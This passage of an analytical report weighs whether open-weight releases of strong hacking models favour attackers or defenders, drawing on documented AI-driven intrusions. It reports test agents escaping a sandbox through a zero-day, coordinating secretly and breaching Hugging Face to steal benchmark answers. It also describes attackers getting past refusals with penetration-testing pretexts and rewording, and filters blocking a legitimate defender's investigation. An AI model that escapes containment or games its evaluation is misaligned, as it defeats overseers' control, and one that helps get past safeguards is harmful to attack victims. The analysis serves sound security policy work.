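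Releasing patches faster doesn't help on machines whose owners install them late. Companies often test patches before installing them, and many fixes require downtime. According to KIberblick, Ament and colleagues are especially concerned about router firmware and phone operating systems, because those updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Keeping source code private may not protect such devices for long, since Mythos Preview worked from compiled Windows programs. Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow as open-weight models improve, though they haven't tested an open-weight model on this task.

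## What recorded attacks show

Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox had no victims, but since November 2025 AI companies and security researchers have documented real intrusions in which agents did much of the work. Journalists often describe the AI in these cases as "open-source", which can mislead because an open-source harness can run a closed model, and an attacker can use an open-weight model through its developer's service without downloading the weights. Readers need to know which model the attacker used and who was running it before they can draw conclusions about the risk of releasing weights.

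### The DeepSeek campaign against 460 targets

In August 2026, reports circulated that Chinese hackers were using DeepSeek's models in large-scale attacks. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in an incident database, states that the hackers had more than doubled their volume of attacks. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, and a higher volume does not necessarily mean more successful attacks.

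Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published more detailed evidence on 30 July. It traced one campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker in the city of Zhuhai, who tried to exploit more than 460 targets through a mix of autonomous and manual work. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, so about 3% of the attempts are known to have succeeded. The true number of successes may be higher, because the attacker had deleted a file listing further targets. The attacker achieved all 14 confirmed successes by hand, with conventional methods.

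Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 460 targets the agent handled. Of the seven vulnerabilities it lists, the agent worked on two and the human on five, although the human never ran the code for one of those five.

The evidence for autonomy comes from a single session on 7 May. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the attacker after the initial task. The DeepSeek model, running in an open-source harness, first looked for machines with a recently published flaw. It found 84 candidates, but only one was vulnerable, and that machine's settings blocked the exploit. The model then compared ten families of software and chose a program with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attempts on those three also failed, because the exploit required a setting that none of them had. The model identified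 this requirement only after it had picked its targets, and it had not broken into any machine by the end of the recovered log.

Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that autonomous attacks are workable and that "the margin of failure was narrow". This has some support, since the model changed its plan sensibly after the first failure and less carefully configured machines would have been vulnerable to the attack. But an attack that failed on every machine it reached is weak evidence of what would happen on others. Unit 42 also writes that the system did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. This seems exaggerated, since the search ended with about 40 machines, which a person with an ordinary scanning program could check in an afternoon.

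The attacker's harness sent its requests to DeepSeek's own API rather than to a self-hosted copy of the model, so DeepSeek could have monitored or blocked them. The campaign shows that an attacker could use DeepSeek's service for hacking, which would have been possible even if the company had kept the model's weights private.

Unit 42 thinks the attacker probably chose DeepSeek because its safety controls were minimal. OpenAI gave some support for this by confirming that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. It also said that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. A closed model may still have contributed to the successful attacks. The attacker had given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns "notable".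 The attacker had turned off local storage of Codex's conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can check what Codex did in those folders.

Researchers learned all this because the agent, when asked to start a file server, mistakenly exposed the attacker's entire home directory to the internet, including passwords for AI services, target lists and session logs. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, emptying exploit folders after use. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew (*Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*) that the team could read the instructions the attacker had given the models.

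### A more damaging attack with a DeepSeek model

A later campaign did more damage. It targeted PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. PaperCut's developer issued emergency patches on 27 August for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, another attacker began using AI to develop exploits for the same flaws. The attacker had a working attack on real systems in under four hours and eventually deployed hundreds of agents. The security company GreyNoise identified the model as one of DeepSeek's, running in Codex. A second company, Blackpoint, observed the same campaign and recovered files from a directory the attacker had left exposed.

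The CyberSec Guru's *The AI swarm that breached 440 PaperCut servers worldwide* (2026) uses 440 as the number of breached servers in its headline, but also as the number of targets in its text. An attack that succeeded against every target would be unusual, so the number breached may well be lower.

The attacker's "self-hosted" laboratory was a private copy of a vulnerable PaperCut installation, where the agents could practise before attacking anyone. Self-hosting the laboratory doesn't reveal where the DeepSeek model ran, because an attacker could do that while sending every request to a commercial AI service.

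The campaign shows how combining one company's software with another company's model can weaken safeguards. When Codex runs a DeepSeek model, the requests go to whoever hosts that model, so OpenAI cannot block them.

### Agents against Taiwan's government

On 12 August, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on an Asian government it didn't name. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the government was Taiwan's (Paganini, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*). Text connected with the attack tool was in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional script used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. This suggests a Chinese-speaking operator but doesn't establish that the Chinese state was involved, and Dream has not attributed the attack to it.

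The attack lasted about four days in early July. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the system launched 12 waves of attacks, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents compromised 85 government accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records and established lasting access to a government web application. They exploited known kinds of weakness, such as predictable passwords, and used no zero-days. When one route failed, the system searched published security research for another, and separate agents rechecked its findings.

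Accounts differ on what happened beyond these systems. Some describe a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies as victims. But CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as writing that the system was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, which is a step towards a breach rather than a breach itself.

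Accounts also differ on how much people did. Dream emphasises that the agents could change tactics without human direction. Taiwan's digital ministry told CNN that the attackers took "a hybrid approach" that combined conventional operations with agents (*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). These accounts can both be true, since the agents may have chosen their own steps within an operation that people planned and supplemented. Dream also stresses that a system this effective takes careful adjustment, so skilled people probably did considerable work before the four days began. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the work people did.

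The ministry's statement makes it much more likely that the attack was real, but it is less alarming than Dream's account. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the ministry said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident. Dream, which sells cyberdefence to governments, has an interest in making them feel exposed, and a government has an interest in appearing to have coped.

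Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files that revealed the structure around the model, including two open-source agent harnesses, but the model itself remains unidentified, as *Farming The Mainframe* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026) points out. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes the agents, which numbered up to eight, as "eight open-source AI models", but eight agents can all be copies of one model, and that model can be closed.

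In the Taiwan case, the attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting their work as authorised penetration testing. This suggests that they had not removed the model's refusals, because they would hardly have needed the pretext if they had. It doesn't show whether the model was open-weight or closed, since a plausible pretext works fairly often on both kinds. The case is good evidence that agents can carry out much of an attack on a real government, but it isn't evidence for or against releasing weights.

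### Two cases with closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic told Axios that the model automated 80 to 90% of the campaign (Axios, *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, 2025). The hackers targeted large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases (Security Today, *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign*, 2025). Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

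If Anthropic's percentages measure working time, people did between a tenth and a fifth of the usual work, and the same staff could have run five to ten campaigns instead of one. But the percentages may measure steps instead, and the steps people did could have included the slowest ones. CyberScoop notes that the campaign still needed significant human work.

An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, with no criminal involved. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had entered its internal systems, stolen credentials and left a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agent was its own. TechNode reports that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on the ExploitGym benchmark, with most safeguards against hacking turned off. The models escaped their restricted test environment through a zero-day,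 then used stolen credentials and further zero-days to reach Hugging Face's production database, which held solutions to the benchmark.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised scepticism about OpenAI's account, because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises it. METR later investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

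This is unusually strong evidence of capability, because the agents broke into a company that had real defences and had not agreed to be a target. It isn't evidence of how often criminals misuse closed models, since OpenAI itself had lowered the safeguards. An attacker who removes the refusals from an open-weight model creates much the same condition, though with a weaker model. Statistics that combine deliberate attacks with models escaping from tests are hard to interpret. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), for example, includes both in its list of seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026.

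### The October 2026 wave

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the largest case of October by searching the internet for exposed copies of an agent platform popular with hackers. From about 2 October, he found roughly two dozen copies in malicious use and could watch the agents at work. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) describes the most active user, a Chinese-speaking hacker who had started on 25 September. By mid-October, the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies, including the farm machinery maker Deere.

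The human wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left nearly everything else to the agents. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $4 per website. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so each success cost about $50.

Successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours, so a hundred of them represent about 2,300 hours of agent work. The agents did this in three weeks, whereas a person working full time would need more than a year to put in as many hours, although an expert might need fewer per site. The attacker's gain was therefore largely, but not entirely, one of scale. Fagerland was impressed by some of the techniques, which included finding a subtle weakness in a large company's control panel after its main application had proved secure.

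The damage is less clear than the number of break-ins. Deere found no sign that the hacker had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Satter could not establish how much data the hacker took. Other hackers Fagerland observed had more obvious criminal aims. One stole a large set of credit card records, and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

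The hacker appeared to be using "a mixture of China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code", in Satter's words. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, treats both as models, but Claude Code is a harness that can also run Chinese models. The agents may have used both DeepSeek and Claude models, or only a DeepSeek model running in Claude Code. The reported use of DeepSeek is the best evidence connecting the October attacks to a developer of open-weight models. It doesn't show that anyone self-hosted an open-weight model, and a bill measured in tokens is at least as consistent with the use of a paid service.

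The evidence for the other cases is thinner still. On 18 October, the founder of OpenCode, a coding platform, wrote that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours. The attackers broke into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700. In South Korea and Japan, investigators or the press attributed a series of intrusions to criminals using AI. Nothing in these reports links the attacks to open-weight models.

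The same problem affects cases from before October. The security company Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had broken into seven organisations with Cursor, a coding tool. It later documented an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that a ransomware attacker said during negotiations that "frontier" models had done the work. The attacker had good reason to exaggerate, and "frontier" could refer to a leading open-weight or closed model.

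Some of the October wave may also reflect increased detection. Fagerland began finding exposed platforms when he started looking for them, and the hacker he watched had already been active for a week. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that autonomous attacks are becoming more common because the tools have improved. The test results make that plausible, but the number of published cases also depends on how many researchers are searching and where.

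### Why known cases are a biased sample

Attacks come to light in different ways depending on who runs the model.

| Case | Model | Who ran the model | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against 460 targets | DeepSeek, in the autonomous part | DeepSeek | The agent exposed the attacker's files |
| PaperCut | DeepSeek | Unclear | Security companies observed the attacks and found an exposed directory |
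| Taiwan | Unknown | Unknown | Dream found an archive online |
| Websites of over 100 companies | DeepSeek, possibly Claude | Unclear | The attacker left the agent platform exposed |
| Espionage disclosed in 2025 | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic detected misuse of its service |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI models | OpenAI | The victim detected it, and OpenAI identified its models |

Anthropic could find the espionage campaign because it could see the requests sent to its model. Developers cannot see requests sent to a self-hosted model, so an attack that uses such a model becomes known only if a victim notices it or the attacker makes a mistake.

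A victim who notices an attack may still be unable to tell which model was responsible. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse thousands of recorded actions but could not identify the attacker's model. OpenAI, which had been running the agents, later disclosed it. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on a private server, the model would have remained unknown.

The attackers in the table who exposed their own files were careless at least once. This part of the record leaves out people who secure their servers properly, and they are probably better at other parts of an attack too. A more careful operator might therefore get better results from the same model than the failures of DeepSeek's agent in May suggest. Security companies also have more reason to publish a dramatic success than the many dull failures they see, which biases the record toward successful attacks.

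A calculation shows how little a short list of cases can establish. Suppose that investigators publicly identify only 1% of attacks that use a self-hosted model, and that each discovery is independent. If there had been 100 such attacks, the chance of no known case would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each attack independently had a 1% chance of being publicly recorded, the chance that 300 attacks would all go unrecorded would be about 5%. Under these assumptions, an empty record would be reasonable evidence against many hundreds of attacks, but not against dozens. The 1% is invented, and the real figure is unknown. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October, and the same reasoning applies to that absence.

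None of this shows that hidden attacks are common. Self-hosting might still be rare, because many attackers don't seem to need it. The attacker in Zhuhai could use DeepSeek's API without renting a server or setting up a model of several hundred gigabytes, and the service did not stop the session. Ji notes that open models can be cheaper than closed ones but harder to set up. If DeepSeek and other hosts began to detect and ban attackers as OpenAI did, some attackers would probably move to private copies. The number of known cases could then fall while the number of attacks stayed the same.

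## Whether open-weight releases help attackers more than defenders

Even a complete record of attacks would show only half of what a release does, because the organisations under attack can download the same model. The case against releasing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking therefore has to compare the two sides. It rests on five premises:

1. The model can do serious harm.
2. Its safeguards won't hold once people have the weights.
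3. Attackers have no equally good alternative.
4. Defenders gain less from the release than attackers do.
5. Nobody can undo the release.

Someone who defends a release needs to refute only one of the first four claims. The conclusion that a release does net harm doesn't depend on the release being permanent, but permanence makes a mistake more harmful.

### Lambert's argument that an open Mythos would have been "fine"

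Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputes how serious the harm would be. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, he called an open-weight model of that strength a more nuanced case than earlier scares about open models, because the risk to computer systems was less hypothetical (*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*). He went further on 6 October, in an argument that *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes in full.

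Lambert wrote that people had warned in April that Mythos Preview would destabilise society if it fell into the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of ability, and anyone could download it, but more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in security incidents and agreed that a leak would have been bad for society, but he thought it would have looked like an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. He thought those who warned of unprecedented harm from current open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

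Later that month, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major security incident, though Lambert notes that the crypto industry has always had many hacks and so is a poor indicator. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his argument, "but I'm nervous about it", and that he isn't a security expert. He also conceded that he should have defined "fine", by which he meant that the software industry would be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He admitted that the word understates this for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period.

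His argument is strongest against the most dramatic warnings. He cites the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic itself said that the fallout "could be severe", a weaker claim that a month without serious incidents does little to disprove.

The inference from GLM-5.3 back to April is weaker. Selected defenders had been finding vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview since April. If they fixed many of these before GLM-5.3 came out, attackers in September faced better-protected software than they would have in April. The quiet month would then be partly a result of the restriction that Lambert thinks was unnecessary. Nobody has published how many of those flaws were fixed by the end of August, so the size of this effect is unknown.

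Acceleration can also cause a good deal of harm. If successful attacks double every year and a release brings the whole trend forward by four months, there would be 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as many attacks at any given time as without the release. About a quarter more organisations would be victims, even though no single month would look like a disaster.

This makes Lambert's disagreement with the closed developers smaller than it seems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that the coming release of GLM-5.3's weights was "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape" (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). Fasano and colleagues wrote that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors. Lambert could accept Brockman's statement almost unchanged.

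### How long absence of harm has to last

Just over a month is a short time to see the effects of a release. An attacker has to set up the model, choose targets and break in, and then someone has to discover the attack, investigate it and publish. In the DeepSeek campaign that Unit 42 traced, 12 weeks passed between the recorded session and the report. Dream described the attack on Taiwan more than five weeks after it began. If an attacker had started using GLM-5.3 on the day of its release and a report had also taken 12 weeks, it would have appeared in late November.

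A simple model shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose that if the warnings are right, attackers carry out four serious attacks a month with the model, investigators publicly trace one in ten of them to it, and no attack can come to light in the first month. The chance that no attack is publicly known t months after release is then

e^(−4 × 0.1 × (t − 1)).

Suppose also that no such attacks would occur if the warnings were wrong, and that an observer initially thinks the warnings are equally likely to be right or wrong.

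| Months since release | Chance of no known attack if the warnings are right | Observer's remaining belief in the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Lambert's first post) | 89% | 47% |
| 3 | 45% | 31% |
| 6 | 14% | 12% |
| 12 | 1% | 1% |

With these invented numbers, Lambert's observation in early October should have lowered the observer's belief by only three percentage points. But some harms, such as a regional power failure, are obvious even if no one traces them to a model. If all four monthly attacks were that obvious, the observer's belief would already have fallen to 23%. A few weeks of calm is therefore decent evidence against imminent chaos, but a moderate rise in ordinary break-ins might take a year to confirm or rule out.

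It is hard to tell from the events of October whether attackers or defenders benefited more. A surge in disclosed vulnerabilities may mean that defenders are finding and fixing more flaws, and Lambert takes a report that incident responders were strained as a sign of "the system working". The disclosures may also give attackers more flaws to use against anyone who hasn't updated their software.

### Who gains commercially from each position

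Both companies giving the warnings sell closed models. Brockman's essay advises readers to adopt OpenAI's coding agent and apply to its access programme for defenders, though he adds that competitors' tools would also work. Lawfare repeats a claim, from a source Axios described as close to the Trump administration, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. In a July statement of Anthropic's position, Dario Amodei wrote that the company has never advocated a ban, and he acknowledged that banning American businesses from using such models would shield American AI companies from competition.

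Some supporters of open weights also have a commercial interest in the debate. On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. By early August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI has therefore both warned about a particular open-weight release and defended open weights in general. These positions are consistent with each other, but they don't fit the view that closed developers only want to eliminate their rivals.

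CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which have no model to sell, found large gains in GLM-5.3's abilities. No independent body has made a comparable measurement of the net effect on security, so parties with a commercial interest still dominate that part of the argument.

### What attackers could use instead

Refusals trained into an open-weight model are easy to remove, but closed models' safeguards may not hold either, which would weaken the argument that open-weight releases favour attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill and stored a CV on the server he was attacking from. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged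 nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on.

The case undermines any claim that closed models are safe by default. The two kinds of release still differ, because those ten flags gave OpenAI and Anthropic a chance to investigate the account. But researchers learned of the campaign from a copy of the hacker's working directory, so the case gives little reason to trust the monitoring that closed services make possible.

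Attackers may also not need a frontier model. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan acknowledges that malicious groups can cause real harm without the most advanced models, because so many organisations run old or unpatched software. Uren thinks the hacker could have automated his work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. If so, a stronger release would have helped him little, and its marginal risk for that kind of crime would be low.

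Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such models, which are often more expensive and harder to get. But skilled researchers are not the people who gain the most ability from these models. And the point about cost and access applies to restricted models like Mythos, not to weights that anyone can download.

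When GLM-5.3 came out, the alternatives were clearly worse for building advanced exploits, so an attacker who wanted this ability without a provider watching had no equal substitute in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure to write a complete exploit in July's tests as a reason to think the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, but GLM-5.3 later wrote several complete exploits.

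### Whether defenders gain as much

The signatories of the July letter argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable capabilities to detect and respond to threats. They include the security company CrowdStrike and Mozilla, whose browser Epoch AI later attacked with GLM-5.3. Amodei replied that broad access seemed "at least as likely" to favor attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where making a vaccine takes far longer than spreading a virus. The comparison fits software less well, since a developer can fix a browser in days and send the fix to every user.

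Equal access can nevertheless favour attackers, because a model speeds up some steps of defence more than others. Suppose attackers need 200 days to find and exploit a flaw, and the software's maker needs 100 days to find and fix it. A customer is then safe if they install the fix in less than 100 days. If a new model makes both sides ten times as fast at finding, fixing and exploiting flaws but doesn't speed up installation, attackers need 20 days and the maker needs 10, so the customer must install the fix in less than 10 days to be safe.

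| Who has the model | Attackers need | The maker needs | Time the customer has to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| The maker only | 200 days | 10 days | 190 days |
| Both | 20 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Attackers only | 20 days | 100 days | None |

When both sides have the model, the maker still finds the flaw first, but a customer who takes a month to install updates goes from safe to exposed. The example leaves out how many flaws there are and whether both sides find the same ones. Whatever the exact numbers, giving both sides the same speed-up hurts anyone whose slowest step is one the model can't speed up.

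The "maker only" row roughly describes what Anthropic tried to achieve by restricting Mythos Preview. Makers who already have access to a stronger closed model gain less from a release like GLM-5.3 than attackers who don't. This seems the best support for the premise that defenders gain less.

AI may help defenders more in the long run. Brockman expects it to shift the economics of security towards them by writing safer code and proving mathematically that programs are free of certain flaws. Once someone removes an exploitable flaw from a widely used program, it is gone for every attacker, and the number of old flaws is finite. He also had GPT-5.6 Sol check his personal website, where it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. But nobody else depended on that website, so he could let an agent change its settings and move it to another host immediately. A hospital can't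 repair its records system with so little caution. Brockman's example also used a closed model, not an open-weight one.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Restricted access works best for the makers of important software, because one company's fix can protect all of its users. It works less well for the victim of an attack, who has to investigate their own systems. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, after an agent broke into its network.

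Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its team first tried to analyse the attack with leading models behind commercial APIs. The providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Agents using the model went through the full attack log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model was self-hosted, the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's systems.

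Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to detect the attack. According to Hugging Face's account, a monitoring system that uses language models detected the attack, and the team used GLM-5.2 for the later analysis.

The case shows that safeguards can hinder a defender who is investigating an attack. The filters couldn't distinguish the investigators from attackers, and the intruder faced no such obstacle. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its complaint is specific and the explanation is plausible.

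This case doesn't show that open release helps defenders on balance. One investigation can't be weighed against an unknown number of attacks. Reading logs is also a different skill from writing exploits. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though it had achieved almost nothing on the hardest exploit tests, so the case supports releasing capable general models more than releasing the strongest hacking models. A version with weaker exploit skills might have worked just as well.

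Verified access could also have solved part of the problem. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, and Brockman advises companies to get approval before they need it. Even with approval, the team would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face recommends having a vetted model ready on one's own infrastructure, but writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

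Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East argues more broadly that most countries should build their defences on open models. Anthropic's programme for its most capable hacking models covered about 150 organisations, chosen because they were cyber defenders or ran critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face was neither. Yadav argues that nobody can list the next victims in advance, and that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has almost no way into the programme. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, similarly worries that stricter rules and filters would hold back the startups and independent researchers who develop new defences.

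This is the strongest argument that open release helps defenders, because it concerns those whom restricted access leaves out. But a download gives them only the model. Hugging Face had the hardware and specialists to start using GLM-5.2 within days, while the hospital might have neither. A poorly staffed organisation could well gain less from the weights than its attackers do.

### What permanence adds

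An example shows how much permanence can raise the cost of a mistaken release. Suppose a developer thinks a release has an 80% chance of doing net good, worth 1 unit a month, and a 20% chance of doing net harm, worth 5 units a month. The model will matter for a year, and any harm will become clear after two months. If the developer can withdraw the model at that point, the expected value is

0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 5 × 2 = 7.6.

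If it can't, the expected value is

0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 5 × 12 = −2.4.

The same beliefs about the model justify offering it as a service and count against publishing its weights.

Supporters of open weights can object that a permanent release doesn't have a permanent effect, because within a year better models will be available and software makers will have fixed many of the flaws the old one could exploit. The calculation allows for this by counting only 12 months. If the model mattered for only three months, the permanent release would have a net value of −0.6, close to break-even. But old models become harmless only where people update their software, and a model that can exploit the flaws of 2026 will still be useful against machines that have those flaws in 2030.

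### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the capability lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about open models that might escape human control, saying that closed models would give people about six months' warning. It finds human misuse more troubling.

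The lag helps an organisation only if the fix reaches its machines in time. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day a closed model becomes capable of finding it, and the software's maker takes 45 days to release a fix. Customers then have about 75 days to install it if the lag is four months, or about 165 days if it is seven. Someone whose browser updates every week is protected in either case. A company that installs updates once a quarter may need the longer lag. A hospital with a scanner that is updated once a year could miss both deadlines, and the lag doesn't help if the scanner's maker no longer releases fixes for it.

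Preparation can make things worse for those who patch slowly. Published fixes give attackers clues, as in the Firefox experiment, so the hospital's scanner is at greater risk once the fix comes out than when nobody knew about the flaw. The hospital still benefits if attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves, but far less than the browser user does.

Organisations that can't update in time need other protection, such as disconnecting the scanner from the internet. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI), recommends such protections, which it calls "compensating controls", where a patch would disrupt essential services. It also asks governments to fund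 hospitals and water utilities that lack the staff or money to act.

Two months earlier, on 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States had issued a similar warning. They wrote of AI's effect on cyber risk: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged leaders to patch faster, replace or isolate unsupported systems, limit access to critical ones and rehearse their response to a breach, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The agencies didn't mention open-weight models.

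Uren read their statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. He argues that policymakers should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, and should prioritize securing computer systems over guardrails and export bans. That advice is sound whatever happens to open weights, since the successful hacker he cites used closed models.

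Delaying the spread of such models may still help. Uren calls securing those systems "a heavy lift", and it will take time. A few extra months would let the company that patches quarterly finish a round of updates, but would help the hospital only if someone used them to isolate or replace its scanner.

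## Deciding whether and how to release weights

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on the developer, who chooses when to publish the weights and what to test beforehand. Developers have often estimated the risk of an open release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method is flawed because it tests the released version, which attackers don't have to use.

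### What the test has to assume

An attacker can spend money on changing the weights, improving the harness or making more attempts. For a budget B, the result that matters is the best one the attacker can afford:

worst case(B) = max capability(m, h, k),

where m is a modification of the model, h is a harness, k is the number of attempts, and together they cost no more than B. A test of the shipped model measures only one combination, with m set to "none". Apart from chance, its result can equal the worst case or fall below it, but can't exceed it.

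The shortfall can be large. In the tests described earlier, GLM-5.2 solved about four times as many tasks in one harness as in another, and Z.ai more than doubled its exploit-writing score by training the same base model further. The worst case also grows more severe after release, because harnesses improve and computing gets cheaper while the weights stay public. A developer therefore has to plan for attackers who are better equipped than they were on release day.

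### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate this ceiling in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at the company assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. For the cybersecurity test, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line and web access but blocking sites that carried solutions. They tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training and on five cyber ranges, four of which were easy.

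After this training, the score on the professional challenges was slightly higher, but by less than the margin of error, and still below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. No model completed a cyber range without hints. Other ways of improving gpt-oss's performance, such as training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

According to Wallace and colleagues, removing the model's refusals did not help with the hacking tasks because the original model had never refused them. Web access rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working as an agent, such as misjudging time limits or dropping a promising approach too early. In biology, by contrast, the same kind of treatment raised scores substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web.

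They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching source code on its own machines, but doing so on someone else's live network would probably reveal the attack.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The company was judging its own product, but it published a far harder test than counting refusals and disclosed the test's weaknesses. The practice set was small and contained no real zero-days, and the harness was basic. The researchers also didn't give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models.

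The small gain is poor evidence about models released in 2026. A model that uses its time poorly won't gain much from hacking practice, but recent models are much better agents, so practice could help them more. Practice material is also easier to produce now. Wallace and colleagues wrote that experts must collect it carefully. A year later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai needed more training environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build them. If attackers can do the same, a worst-case test with 264 challenges would fall well short of the worst case.

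### What $36 of computing added

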